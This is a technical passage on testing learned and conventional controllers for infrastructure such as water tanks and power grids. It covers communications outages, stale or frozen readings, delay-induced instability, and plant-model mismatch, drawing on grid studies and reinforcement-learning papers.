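A monthly report would show "90% of messages delivered" for both networks. The outages in NERC's records lasted from 25 minutes to eleven and a half hours, which is much more like the second network. In practice, the chance of a repair finishing is not the same in every five-minute period, since a technician may need three hours to reach the site. Testers should therefore use the site's own record of outage lengths if it has one.

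Sending every message twice also helps less when losses are clustered. If a network loses 40% of messages independently, it loses both copies only 16% of the time. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for cooperating simulated robots, examined a communication method that uses such copies. With 40% independent loss, robots using this method reached 86.1% of their waypoints, compared with 55.0% for ordinary messaging. The tests then used a Gilbert–Elliott channel, a standard model of clustered loss that switches at random between a good state and a bad one. The good state lost 2% of messages and the bad state 95%, and the channel had a 90% chance of staying in its current state at each step. Two copies sent together in the bad state both fail about 90% of the time. Duplication still beat ordinary messaging at every loss rate, but its benefit shrank. A second copy sent by another route,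 or much later, would protect better against an outage.

### A power grid with no communications

Region-wide communications outages are too rare and too dangerous to study by experiment. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018), a study for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, simulated one instead. In the simulation, the western North American grid had lost every communications link, including telephones and radios, but local controllers and protective relays still worked.

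A grid can balance supply and demand for some time without communications because generators can detect an imbalance from the grid's frequency. When demand exceeds supply, generators across the grid slow down and the frequency falls below 60 Hz. Most generators have a governor that measures the frequency locally and responds by raising output, which engineers call droop control. If this is not enough, relays at substations disconnect some customers.

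Power station staff cannot tell from the grid's frequency where power is flowing. In the first scenario, communications fail at about 04:00, when demand is lowest, and demand nearly doubles by about 17:00. Normally, a central schedule assigns the increase to particular stations so that no line carries too much. Without the schedule, staff at each station raise output when they see the frequency fall, and the stations that react fastest supply the most. The study calls this dispatch drift.

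To estimate its effect, Guttromson and colleagues used a simplified model of the western grid at its daily peak. They ran 1,000 calculations, each time randomly varying every generator's output by up to 15% either way while keeping total supply equal to demand. In some, the flow between Oregon and California far exceeded what the lines could carry. Relays would probably have disconnected lines before the flow got that high, pushing the power onto other lines and risking a cascade. About 13% of the calculations reached no solution, which the researchers took as a sign of strained voltages but not as proof of a collapse.

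The second scenario concerned an automatic protection scheme similar to the one PacifiCorp disarmed in Wyoming. In a detailed model with more than 3,000 generators, the sudden loss of 1,400 MW of generation in Arizona drew more power south through Oregon. With communications working, the scheme disconnected 1,000 MW of generation on the Columbia River and prevented excessive flow into California. Without communications, it could not act. Staff who knew the scheme was unavailable would normally reduce the flow beforehand by 300 to 400 MW, but this requires coordination between power stations in several states, which the loss of communications also prevented.

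According to the study, losing communications would not by itself upset a steadily running grid. The danger would grow as demand moved away from the last valid schedule, and operators would have to deliver less power to stay safe. The study mainly recommends a large-scale version of the buffered plan described above. Planners would continually calculate and distribute an emergency schedule that needs no central control, so every power station would already have it when the links failed. The study also proposes a separate system to show how far an outage extends, because a station that has lost its link cannot tell whether the rest of the region has too.

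These results describe what could happen rather than what is likely. The researchers assumed the 15% range, and a narrower range produced fewer unsolved cases. They also say that partial losses are the most probable kind, but they did not analyse any because that would have required a joint model of the grid and its communications. Partial loss may be harder for an automatic controller to notice. A total loss of messages is obvious, but a controller that still receives half of its data may keep optimising on that half.

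### Learned controllers with missing messages

Recent experiments test learned controllers directly, though mostly on simulated robots and benchmark tasks. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) tested controllers on 25 simulated control tasks over two Gilbert–Elliott channels, one with heavier losses. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, tolerated a few missing messages but deteriorated severely on the channel with heavier losses. It lost more than 30% of its performance in 10 of the 25 tasks. Because the results varied between tasks, a policy's tolerance of message loss on one plant is poor evidence of its tolerance on another.

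Results can be better when the controller keeps planning ahead. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested four simulated robots that exchanged messages to avoid one another. Their policies were trained with no message loss, then tested with up to 95% of messages removed, in 50 runs per test. Success declined gradually, which the paper attributes to the way each robot repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions. At 95% loss, an example run ended with only one robot completing its task. A gradual decline in average success is less encouraging for a chemical plant than for a group of robots, because one failure in 50 may be unacceptable at a plant.

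Developers can also include message loss in training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes an earlier method called Message-Dropout, which randomly discards messages between agents during training so that they learn to cope without them. The paper criticises this and similar methods for working mainly in specific scenarios. Such training may not prepare a policy for clustered losses. If a trainer discards 10% of messages independently, the policy will almost certainly never experience a 20-step outage, even in a very long training run. It learns to bridge short gaps, and a test with the same kind of loss will show only that it can do this.

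*Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Aqabakee, Behnia and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy with a model learned from data, and the model helps the controller handle random losses of both measurements and commands. The paper demonstrates the method in a case study of power-system stability, one of the closer matches to infrastructure. The method still needs data to learn from, which it would not receive during a complete outage.

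A more basic design choice is whether one central controller or many local ones should run the plant. Local controllers are less affected when links fail, but they work with less information. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements on a standard simulated grid with 10 generators. Each controller had to steady the generators after a short circuit, and the 24 trials covered eight fault locations and three fault durations.

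| Controller | Information used | Trials stabilised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, central | The whole grid | 24 of 24 | 43.24 s |
| Conventional, local | Its own generator | 0 of 24 | – |
| Learned, local with messages | Its own generator and the frequencies of two others | 24 of 24 | 11.95 s |

With only two outside measurements each, the learned controllers did better than the central one. However, no learned controller ran without those measurements, so the trials do not show how much of the improvement came from learning. Al-Refai and colleagues leave packet loss to future work. If both measurements were lost, each learned controller would have only its own generator's data, much like the local controller that failed every trial. The two neighbours that supply the measurements also change with each fault, so a real installation would need a way to find out which lines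 had opened.

In other simulations, local controllers worked well without communication. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) simulated a data centre during a sudden drop in grid voltage. A central controller with a 50-millisecond delay kept voltages well within 10% of normal. Local controllers that acted every 5 milliseconds also stabilised voltages, but needed more kinds of equipment to do so. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) found that trained voltage controllers on a model of a university microgrid improved steadily with more communication, and the version with none was designed to remain stable.

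These three comparisons measure the value of working communication, but not what happens when a controller designed to use messages stops receiving them. Such a controller may perform worse than one that never had them. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) tested links that failed with a probability of 90% and found that a central learner became a single point of failure and learned more slowly, but the experiment covered training rather than the operation of a finished controller. For a controller like the one Al-Refai and colleagues built, the most useful next trial would be to repeat the 24 faults with one neighbour's messages missing, then with both neighbours' messages missing, starting at the moment of the short circuit.

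## Why can old data be worse than no data?

A controller that stops receiving readings can detect the gap and switch to a safer setting. If it keeps receiving old readings, it goes on correcting errors that may no longer exist. In the tank, readings that are always 15 minutes old eventually cause an overflow, even if demand never changes and the network delivers every message. With no readings and the pump left at its normal 0.20 m per step, the level would not have changed.

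### How old is a reading?

The age of data at time *t* is

age(*t*) = *t* − *u*(*t*)

where *u*(*t*) is the time at which the sensor took the newest reading that the controller has received. Age grows by one minute every minute until a newer reading arrives. It then drops to the time that reading spent on the way. If the sensor measures every 5 minutes and delivery takes 2 minutes, the age climbs from 2 minutes to 7 and falls back to 2. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes the average age, here 4.5 minutes, from the peak age just before an update, here 7 minutes.

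Network reports usually give delay and throughput, but *On the Age of Information in Multi-Source Queueing Models* (2019) points out that these do not fully capture how fresh the data is. A sensor that reports once an hour over an almost instant link has negligible delay and may lose no messages, yet its data can be an hour old.

The age of data also differs between devices. *Relation between Value and Age of Information in Feedback Control* (2024) therefore defines age separately for the component that decides whether to send an update and for the controller that receives it. A SCADA server might hold a level reading that is one minute old. If the AI controller copies values from that server every 10 minutes, it may act on a reading that is 11 minutes old while the operator's screen looks current.

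### How readings go stale

Delay often builds up in queues. Suppose a gateway, a device that passes messages between two networks, can forward 10 messages a minute but receives 11. The backlog grows by one message a minute, so after two hours each new reading waits behind 120 others and arrives 12 minutes late, even though the gateway has lost nothing. The gateway could keep only the newest reading from each sensor, but discarding too much also leaves the controller with old data. *Task-oriented Scheduling for Networked Control Systems* (2022) counts both discarded messages and those lost on the radio channel among the causes of staleness.

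Retries, busy radio channels and route changes delay readings by varying amounts, so readings can arrive out of order. In *ACP+* (2022), a protocol for keeping data fresh over the internet, the receiver discards an update that arrives after a newer one, and the late update does not change the age of the receiver's data. A controller that uses whatever arrived last would replace the newer reading with the older one.

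A value may freeze at the sensor, for example when a float jams, or later in the data path. Many gateways read the sensor and store its value. If the sensor's cable breaks, a badly configured gateway may keep sending the stored value. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, returns stored values without a standard time stamp, so the repeated value looks new.

Some level sensors save battery power by reporting only when the level has changed by a set amount, say 0.05 m. When no reports arrive, the level may be steady or the sensor may have failed. Software that keeps using the last reported value treats both cases the same.

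A clock fault makes a reading's timestamp wrong without changing its value. Anyone who looked at the date would notice the GPS clock that was 1,024 weeks behind, but an error of a few minutes is harder to notice. If the tank's clock is 15 minutes fast, a reading delayed 15 minutes in a queue arrives with an apparent age of zero.

### Corrections that come too late

Let *x*[*k*] be the tank's deviation from target at step *k*, *g* the gain (the share of the measured deviation that the controller corrects) and *d* the age of the reading in steps. With constant demand,

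*x*[*k*+1] = *x*[*k*] − *g* · *x*[*k*−*d*]

The tank's gain is 0.5. Suppose the level has been steady at 0.40 m above target and the controller starts running on readings that are 15 minutes old, so *d* = 3. It commands zero inflow, and the level reaches the target after 10 minutes. The readings still show it 0.40 m too high, so the inflow stays at zero for two more steps. The level eventually falls to 0.50 m below target. The controller then overcorrects, raising the level to 0.60 m above target, and the swings keep growing until the tank overflows after 195 minutes.

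With 10-minute-old readings and the same starting point, the level swings to 0.30 m below target, then about 0.23 m above, then 0.16 m below, and eventually settles. The level overshoots in both cases during the first half hour, so someone running a short test could easily confuse them.

The level settles only if

0 < *g* < 2 cos(*dπ* / (2*d* + 1))

Levin and May (1976) studied equations of this form for population biology in *A note on difference-delay equations*. In *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method*, Hrabalová and Tomášek credit them with the condition that applies when *d* is 1 or more, and describe it as necessary and sufficient. With fresh data, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − *g*, so the limit on *g* is 2.

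To see where the condition comes from, consider the borderline case, in which the level neither settles nor runs away but swings steadily as *x*[*k*] = cos(*θk*). The two sides of the tank equation are then

- change in level: −2 sin(*θ*/2) · sin(*θk* + *θ*/2)
- correction: −*g* · cos(*θk* − *θd*)

They match at every step if *θ* = *π*/(2*d* + 1) and *g* = 2 sin(*θ*/2), which equals the cosine expression above. One full swing lasts 2*π*/*θ*, or 4*d* + 2 steps. For 15-minute-old data that is 14 steps, or 70 minutes. The test should cover at least two full swings, or 140 minutes, so that the tester can compare successive peaks to see whether they are growing.

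| Oldest reading in use | Gain must be below, if the age is constant | Gain sure to settle below, if the age varies |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
| 10 minutes | 0.618 | 0.556 |
| 15 minutes | 0.445 | 0.406 |

A gain of 0.5 therefore tolerates 10-minute-old data but not 15-minute-old data. Lowering the gain to 0.25 would raise the limit to 25 minutes, but in normal operation a deviation would then take about 12 minutes to halve instead of 5.

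The last column uses a condition that Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, quote from earlier work. If no reading is ever more than *d* steps old, the level settles under any pattern of ages as long as

*g*(*d* + 1) < 3/2 + 1/(2*d* + 2)

These limits are stricter because an irregular delay can be worse than a constant one that is longer on average. With a gain of 0.6 and readings whose ages repeat in the order 0, 5, 10 and 10 minutes, a deviation of *x* is followed by deviations of 0.4*x*, −0.2*x*, −0.8*x* and −1.04*x*. The swing grows by 4% every 20 minutes, and a tank that starts 0.40 m too high overflows after eight hours. If every reading were 10 minutes old, the same controller would settle.

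A controller can therefore pass a test with a constant 10-minute delay but fail on a network whose delay varies and never exceeds 10 minutes. Testers should vary the delay during each test as well as changing its maximum. Engineers can also remove the variation by holding each reading until it is 10 minutes old.

### A level that stops moving

Now suppose the level is 0.2 m below target when the sensor freezes. The controller commands 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 m of inflow at every step and customers take 0.20 m, so the level rises by 0.10 m per step. It reaches the overflow, 1.2 m above where it started, after 12 steps, or 60 minutes. The reading stays at 0.2 m below target, well within the normal range, so a high-level alarm that uses the same sensor never sounds. The frozen link in the Wyoming disturbance lasted slightly longer than 60 minutes.

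The tank behaves exactly as it would if the pump held its last command during an outage, but messages keep arriving, so an alarm for missing messages would not go off.

A controller that adds up past errors can make the problem worse. Suppose the rule also adds a tenth of the accumulated error to the inflow, much as a PID controller does. The frozen error of 0.2 m adds 0.02 m of inflow at the first step, 0.04 m at the second and so on, and the tank overflows within 35 minutes.

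A sensor reading that freezes exactly at the target may do no harm until demand changes, so tests should change demand after the reading freezes.

### What delay does to a learned policy

Most reinforcement-learning methods assume that the present state and the command together determine the probability of each possible next state. This is the Markov property, and Alves Neto explains that delay breaks it for a policy that receives only an old state. What happens next also depends on commands that the old reading does not reflect.

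Suppose a reading taken 15 minutes ago put the tank 0.40 m above target. If the pump has delivered 0.20 m in each of the three steps since, the level is still 0.40 m too high and the right inflow is zero. If it has instead delivered 0, 0.10 and 0.15 m, the level is only 0.05 m too high and the right inflow is 0.175 m. A policy that receives only the old reading has to give the same command in both cases.

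The missing information is the list of commands sent since the reading. With those commands, the policy can work out the present level:

level now = old reading + sum of (inflow − 0.20 m) over the steps since

As with communications gaps, developers can add past commands to the policy's inputs and let it learn this relationship in training. For a server room with 22 commands, including three steps of past commands adds 66 inputs to about 80 measurements. Developers can also calculate the present state with a model and give that to an ordinary policy. If the calculation is right, the tank's deviation again halves every 5 minutes.

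Alves Neto recommends adding history for short, known delays and using predictive models for long but regular ones. For unpredictable delays, he suggests giving the policy a memory and randomly varying the delay during training. None of these methods guarantees safety by itself, so for critical systems he recommends an explicit safety mechanism, such as a filter that corrects unsafe commands.

These repairs can fail because, as in an outage, prediction misses any change in demand. If demand falls to 0.15 m, a prediction from a 15-minute-old reading is 0.15 m too low, and the level settles 0.25 m above target instead of the 0.10 m that fresh data would give. If demand stops, the level slowly rises to the brim. The prediction is also wrong if the pump missed commands that the controller counted, or if the model is wrong, and a longer delay gives those errors more time to build up.

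A wrong age can make the repair useless. If a fast clock makes a 15-minute-old reading look new, the predictor adds nothing to it, and the tank overflows as before. A policy trained with three past commands has a related problem when a reading is 25 minutes old, because its input no longer includes two of the commands it needs.

### Delays recorded on a 5G network

*Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* tested delay as well as message loss on the same 25 simulated tasks, which range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. It first delayed the readings by a fixed 10, 20 or 30 milliseconds, which is one to three control steps, and then by round-trip times recorded on radio hardware under emulated 5G conditions. Every message carried a time stamp, so its age was available to the controller.

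PPO was again the baseline. For the fixed delays, the researchers also gave it the commands sent since the reading was taken. Their own method, HR3L, predicts the current state from the old reading. Software at the sensor end compresses the state into a short list of numbers and learns how commands change them. When an old message arrives, the controller updates those numbers one time step at a time until they reach the present, then chooses a command.

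The study scored both methods against the better of their two rewards on each task over a perfect link. On average, PPO lost between 35% and 45% of that reward with fixed delays and 80% with recorded delays. HR3L beat PPO on 21 of the 25 tasks but failed to learn three of the others at all, which is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to use it on a new plant without adjustment.

HR3L already scored about 13% higher than PPO over a perfect link, so delay explains only part of the gap. It is fairer to compare each method with its own perfect-link result. By that measure, the two lost similar amounts at a delay of 10 milliseconds, but PPO lost about twice as much as HR3L at 20 and 30 milliseconds. With the recorded delays, PPO's performance fell sharply, while HR3L's stayed close to its perfect-link level.

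A harder test combined the recorded delays with limited network capacity and dropped any message that arrived after a newer one. The controllers worked from camera images, and DrQv2, a learning method designed for images, replaced PPO as the baseline. HR3L lost 34.9% of its reward and DrQv2 lost 59.4%.

The results suggest that a policy given its past commands may not learn to use them well, even when the delay is constant. As in the tank calculation, they also suggest that a varying delay can do more damage than a fixed one. But the tests used simulated robots with accurate time stamps, and none included a frozen reading or a wrong clock.

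### Damping a power grid without knowing the delay

Prediction requires knowing the age of each reading. Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that requirement in *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Groups of generators in different regions can swing against each other, with each swing typically lasting 0.5 to 10 seconds. A wide-area damping controller calms these swings using measurements from distant generators, so it depends on fast communications.

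The usual approach is to estimate each link's delay from the time stamps and correct for it. Kwon and colleagues point out that network disruptions or intruders can corrupt the estimates. They instead trained a controller to keep its results consistent when its inputs are disturbed. The training minimised the average cost of deviations and control effort, subject to a cap on how unpredictable the deviation cost could be. It produced a matrix of gains like the tank's 0.5 rather than a neural network.

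The researchers tested it on a simulated 68-bus grid, a simplified version of the New York and New England networks, with 16 generators and three fast power converters. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The controller acted every 0.01 seconds. Each link had a constant delay, chosen at random up to a maximum of 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10 seconds. The researchers ran 100 scenarios for each maximum.

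The new controller was compared with two conventional controllers, one with errors of up to 15% in its delay estimates and the other with errors of up to 30%. In a worst-case scenario with delays of up to 0.10 seconds, the new controller allowed the smallest frequency swings. The baseline with the 30% error had a larger peak and took longer to settle than the one with the 15% error. The paper plots these swings but does not tabulate them, and it includes no baseline with an accurate delay estimate. The comparison therefore shows that estimation errors worsen frequency control, but not that the new controller would outperform a compensator with an accurate delay estimate.

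The study also compared the controller with a version trained without the cap. The measure of unpredictability was 0.84 without the cap and 0.48 with it, just under the limit of 0.5. Across the 100 scenarios, the capped version had a slightly higher average cost but a much lower maximum cost. That is often a good trade-off for infrastructure, because one severe swing can disconnect equipment.

The cap also raised the damping ratio of the slowest swing from 0.21 to 0.26, so each swing is about 18% as large as the one before, instead of about 26%. These ratios come from equations without delay, so they show stronger damping in general rather than tolerance of old data. Some of the faster swings remained poorly damped, with ratios of 0.03 and 0.04.

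In a separate test, the network lost 2.5% to 10% of packets, and the controller reused its last measurement after each loss. The capped version again had smaller frequency deviations. The tests did not include delays that changed during a run, the condition under which PPO did worst in the 5G experiment.

### Four checks and how they fail

The simplest check subtracts a reading's time stamp from the current time and rejects the reading if it is too old. For the tank, the stability condition sets the limit, since at a gain of 0.5 a delay of 10 minutes is safe and 15 is not. The check should also reject time stamps from the future. It will miss an old reading if a gateway puts its own time on a stored value, or if a fast clock at the tank cancels out the delay. To test for the first fault, an engineer can disconnect the sensor from the gateway and see whether the time stamps keep advancing.

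A controller can get around clock errors by sending the tank a random number and asking for a new reading with that number attached. The reading cannot be older than the time between request and reply, which the controller measures on its own clock. This works only if the device takes a new measurement after the request arrives, so it fails if a gateway attaches the number to a stored value.

Sequence numbers let a controller identify repeated, missing and out-of-order readings without a clock, because the sensor adds one to a counter with every message. This check misses the delay when a first-in, first-out queue delivers every message in order but 15 minutes late. A 16-bit counter also returns to zero after 65,536 messages, which takes about seven and a half months at one message every 5 minutes. A controller that mishandles the restart could reject every fresh reading as old. No ordinary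 trial would last that long, so testers should set the counter just below its maximum and let it roll over.

Heartbeats help show whether a silent report-on-change sensor is still working. If heartbeats arrive but no new level reading does, the level has probably not changed. However, a communications chip can keep sending heartbeats after the program that reads the sensor has crashed. A heartbeat is more reliable if that program sends it and includes a count of measurements taken, although even this cannot detect a jammed float.

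Detecting a jammed float requires checking the values themselves. Water ripples and electronics add noise, so readings from a working sensor should rarely stay identical for long. Suppose two successive healthy readings of the tank match to the nearest centimetre 30% of the time, and treat each comparison as independent. An alarm after six identical readings would catch a frozen value in 25 minutes but would also sound falsely about once every two days. Waiting for 10 identical readings would cut false alarms to about one in eight months, but detection would take 45 minutes, leaving only 15 before the overflow in the frozen-level example. Measuring every minute with the same 10-reading threshold would cut detection to 9 minutes but cause about five times as many false alarms.

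A check for unchanging values can raise false alarms and miss real faults. A sensor that rounds to the nearest 10 cm may report the same level for hours when nothing is wrong. And if dirt blocks the tube that connects a pressure-type level sensor to the water, the measured pressure no longer follows the level, but noise from the electronics can keep the reading changing. The time stamps and sequence numbers are still correct, and the heartbeat still arrives on time. A second sensor with its own connection to the water would expose the fault, unless dirt has blocked that connection too.

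## What happens when the learned model no longer matches the plant?

Suppose every message in the tank's network arrives on time and every reading is correct, but the pump has worn and delivers only 90% of the inflow the controller commands. The learned model still predicts the full amount, so at the normal inflow of 0.20 m per step, each prediction is 2 cm too high. The fault is barely noticeable when the controller gets a fresh level reading at every step, but if it worked from predictions alone, the tank would be empty after 100 steps, a little over eight hours.

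### Where mismatch comes from

Wear changes a plant slowly, but a repair can change it within hours. A new pump that delivers more than the worn one it replaces can make a model as inaccurate as the wear did, so good maintenance may also cause mismatch. A change in topology (how the parts of a network connect) can alter the plant even faster. When a power line disconnects, its power shifts to the remaining lines, and a model learned with the line in service predicts the wrong flows.

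*Adapting to Change* (Raisch, Langtry and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature drift from concept drift in models of buildings. A model fitted to winter data may predict badly in summer, even though the house is the same, because its data include no days without heating. This is feature drift. New insulation causes concept drift, because the same weather and heating now produce a different indoor temperature. The paper also counts new occupants as concept drift, since people give off heat and open windows and the model has no input for either. Last summer's records can help repair a model fitted in winter, but records from before the insulation was added can mislead a model of the insulated house.

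Policies trained on simulators, such as those at Meta and ENEOS, are subject to simulator error from the first day. Conventional models can also be wrong long before any equipment wears out. For example, PacifiCorp's grid model was missing limits on reactive power.

Other controllers can change a plant's behaviour too. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates a grid in which generators and suppliers each choose how much power to produce or take in their own interest. Some have AI, which gives them more information and a wider choice of actions. As the share with AI grew, the overall result for the grid could get worse. Modelling AI as faster or more reliable decisions did not have this effect. According to RAND, the research organisation that published the work, operators without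 AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. The working paper covers one algorithm and has not been peer reviewed, so it shows little more than that this could happen. But a model learned before neighbouring operators changed their controllers would no longer match the grid.

Whatever the cause, the error can take several forms. The table shows how each would appear in the tank's residual, the measured level minus the predicted level.

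| Form | Example in the tank | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gain | The pump delivers 90% of its command | Minus 10% of the commanded inflow |
| Wrong timing | The pump acts one step late | Zero while the command is steady, but not when it changes |
| Missing dynamics | A side chamber, absent from the model, fills and drains as the level moves | Depends on earlier changes in level |
| Unmeasured disturbance | Customers draw 0.222 m per step instead of 0.20 m | Minus 2.2 cm, whatever the command |

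A sticking valve may open both late and too little, which combines two forms of mismatch. Late action is the form most dangerous to stability, because a delay in acting affects the control loop in the same way as an equally long delay in the sensor reading.

### Good control can hide a bad model

With the worn pump, the tank's deviation from target *x* changes like this at each step:

*x*(next) = *x* + 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.5*x*) − 0.20 = 0.55*x* − 0.02

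The level stops changing when 0.45*x* = −0.02, about 4.4 cm below target. At that level, the controller commands 0.222 m and the pump delivers the 0.20 m that customers take. An operator with 2 m of water in the tank would have no reason to worry about 4.4 cm. Even a pump that delivered half of its command would leave the level only 40 cm low, provided it could run hard enough.

Engineers use feedback because it tolerates errors like this, but that tolerance makes a level close to target poor evidence of a good model. Integral action, the part of a PID rule that acts on accumulated error, makes the level even weaker evidence because it keeps raising the inflow until the level is exactly on target. The only sign of the worn pump is then a command 11% higher than it used to be.

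Even that trace is ambiguous, because a healthy pump with customers drawing 0.222 m would produce the same level and command. Testers can distinguish the two cases by changing the command or fitting a flow meter. If the controller doubles its command to 0.444 m for one step, the level rises by 0.2 m with the worn pump and by 0.222 m with the healthy one. A test that scores only how well the level follows its target would miss the fault, so testers should also record commands and predictions, and vary the command during the test.

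### Why optimisers find the errors

Suppose an MPC controller compares 100 pumping plans, each of which would cost €10 in electricity. The model's cost estimates are wrong by random amounts with a standard deviation of €1. On average, the plan that looks cheapest will have an estimated cost of about €7.50, but the controller picks it and the bill is €10. With only 10 plans, the average gap between the estimate and the bill is about €1.50, so a more thorough search with the same model underestimates the cost by more. This is known as the optimiser's curse.

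A learned model's errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, and optimisation tends to move the plant into those conditions. If the model wrongly predicts that a pump is very efficient at a speed it has never run at, the optimiser will choose that speed because of the error.

Ordinary accuracy checks may give no warning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order. For example, if two plans cost 100 and 101, a model that overestimates the first by 1% and underestimates the second by 1% will rank the worse plan higher. Errors also build up along a plan, because the model starts each prediction from its previous one. The worn pump's 2 cm one-step error becomes 40 cm over a 20-step plan. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one-step predictions can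 look accurate on average while a policy learns to exploit the flaws in longer predictions.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) measured how a learned score's accuracy in checks differed from its accuracy in use. The scores were for robot movements rather than models of a plant, but the optimiser's role was similar. On a task with a drawer, the score was right on 88% of the examples held back for checking. When the planner produced 256 proposals of its own, the score's ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Checks could also understate how well a score would work in use. For a hopping robot, the correlation was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's proposals. Infrastructure tests should therefore check a model on the commands that the optimiser proposes, as well as on a sample of old records.

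Other experiments found less exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner overestimated its return, and attributes this to how the value estimates were fitted. It found no sign that a planner with added gradient search, which follows the model's slopes towards better plans, exploited errors more than random sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a pendulum task. It suggests that short plans and replanning at every step limited the effect of model errors, and that training several models and allowing for their disagreement can reduce it further. Both results come from simulated tasks, and neither rules out a serious error in conditions that a plant rarely enters.

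### Less room near a limit

Replanning helps only while the controller can still change something. Suppose the tank's pump accepts commands of up to 0.30 m per step, and every morning demand rises to 0.35 m per step for 10 steps. The model predicts the level will fall 0.05 m per step at the maximum command, or 0.50 m in all. To save on expensive daytime pumping, an MPC controller lets the tank start the peak only 0.50 m above empty.

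The worn pump delivers at most 0.27 m, so the level falls by 0.08 m per step and the tank runs dry about 31 minutes into the 50-minute peak. The controller detects from the first reading that the level is too low, but it is already commanding the maximum. If the tank had started the peak on target, 2.0 m above empty, the same pump would have left 1.2 m of water. A test at an ordinary level with ordinary demand would have shown a harmless offset of a few centimetres.

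The optimisation may also fail before the tank does, because part-way through this peak every plan breaks a limit. Dennstädt (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance*, notes that guaranteeing a solution at every step becomes precarious when the model deviates from the plant. The software needs a rule for which command to send when the optimiser returns no plan.

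### How much mismatch can a controller tolerate?

Mathematical guarantees need a measure of the error. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, use proportional mismatch. Let *f* be the model and *g* the plant, and measure the state *x* and the command *u* from their values at the set point. The mismatch is the largest value of

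|*f*(*x*, *u*) − *g*(*x*, *u*)| / (|*x*| + |*u*|)

over all permitted commands and over the region of states in which the engineers trust the model. An error may therefore grow as the plant moves away from the set point, but only in proportion.

If the controller gives future costs the same weight as present ones, the analysis comes down to one number:

*α* = 1 − *B* · *κ*(*D* · mismatch) − *B*² · e^(−*N*/*B*)

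*N* is the number of steps in the plan. *B* describes how hard the plant is to bring back, since the best recovery must cost no more than *B* times the penalty on the initial deviation for a single step. *D* depends on *B* and the cost weights, and *κ* is a function that starts at zero and rises with the mismatch. If *α* is positive, the deviation after *k* steps is at most

√*B* · (1 − *α*/*B*)^(*k*/2) × the initial deviation

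The deviation therefore shrinks exponentially, although the factor √*B* allows it to grow at first. The total cost on the real plant is at most 1/*α* times the cost the model predicted. Earlier bounds generally got worse as plans got longer and failed for plans of unlimited length. This bound has a floor that holds for any plan length above a minimum, because the controller's stabilising effect counteracts the build-up of errors.

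The tank as it stands does not meet the assumptions, which require the model to be exactly right at the set point. With the worn pump, the level falls by 2 cm in a step when the model predicts no change. Moldenhauer and colleagues note that with such an error, the guarantee is only that the system settles near the target, which is what the tank does. The analysis also allows limits on commands but not on the state, so it would not by itself rule out an overflow.

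If engineers correct the tank's normal command to 0.222 m, the model becomes exact at the set point and the remaining mismatch is 10%. The formula guarantees stability up to a mismatch of about 5% for an MPC controller with long plans and equal weights on squared deviations of level and command. The worn pump exceeds that limit, but this controller would still remove more than half of any deviation at each step. Exceeding the limit is therefore not evidence of instability, and the paper describes its bounds as possibly fairly conservative. In the paper's example, an inverted pendulum, the only mismatch came from approximating the continuous motion in discrete time steps. It was about 0.0000015, and the guarantee covered it for plans of 45 steps or more.

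### Learning a bound from data

One percentage is a crude description of an error that depends on how fast the command changes. An integral quadratic constraint is an inequality that limits the error over a whole run in terms of the inputs that caused it. For the worn pump, with *w* as the error in the delivered inflow, a simple version is

∫ (0.01*u*² − *w*²) d*t* ≥ 0

This means the total squared error never exceeds 1% of the total squared command. Filters that separate slow changes from fast ones allow a different limit at each speed.

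*Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch* (Tang, 2025) estimates such limits from data. In one example, the model omits a delay of up to half a time unit. This causes little error for slow waves, because a slightly late copy is almost the same as the original. A fast wave that arrives half a cycle late is upside down, so the error is twice as large as the wave, and the squared error is four times the squared wave. The correct limit on this ratio of squares therefore rises from zero for slow waves to four for fast ones.

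Tang generated 500 runs with sine waves of random frequency and passed the signals through three filters. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around examples of a single kind, found the constraint that the runs satisfied with the widest margin. The learned limit at frequency *ω* was about 4*ω*²/(1 + *ω*²), which has the right shape. It was too high, and therefore too cautious, at most frequencies, but slightly too low at the highest ones. A controller designed around it would have less protection at those frequencies than its designers expected.

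In the second example, the plant was a simulated chemical reactor and the model was a simple linear model with a delay. The learned limit peaked at a middle frequency. When Tang drove both at that frequency, the model predicted a delayed wave, but the reactor's output did not oscillate. Test planners could use such a peak to choose how fast to vary the commands.

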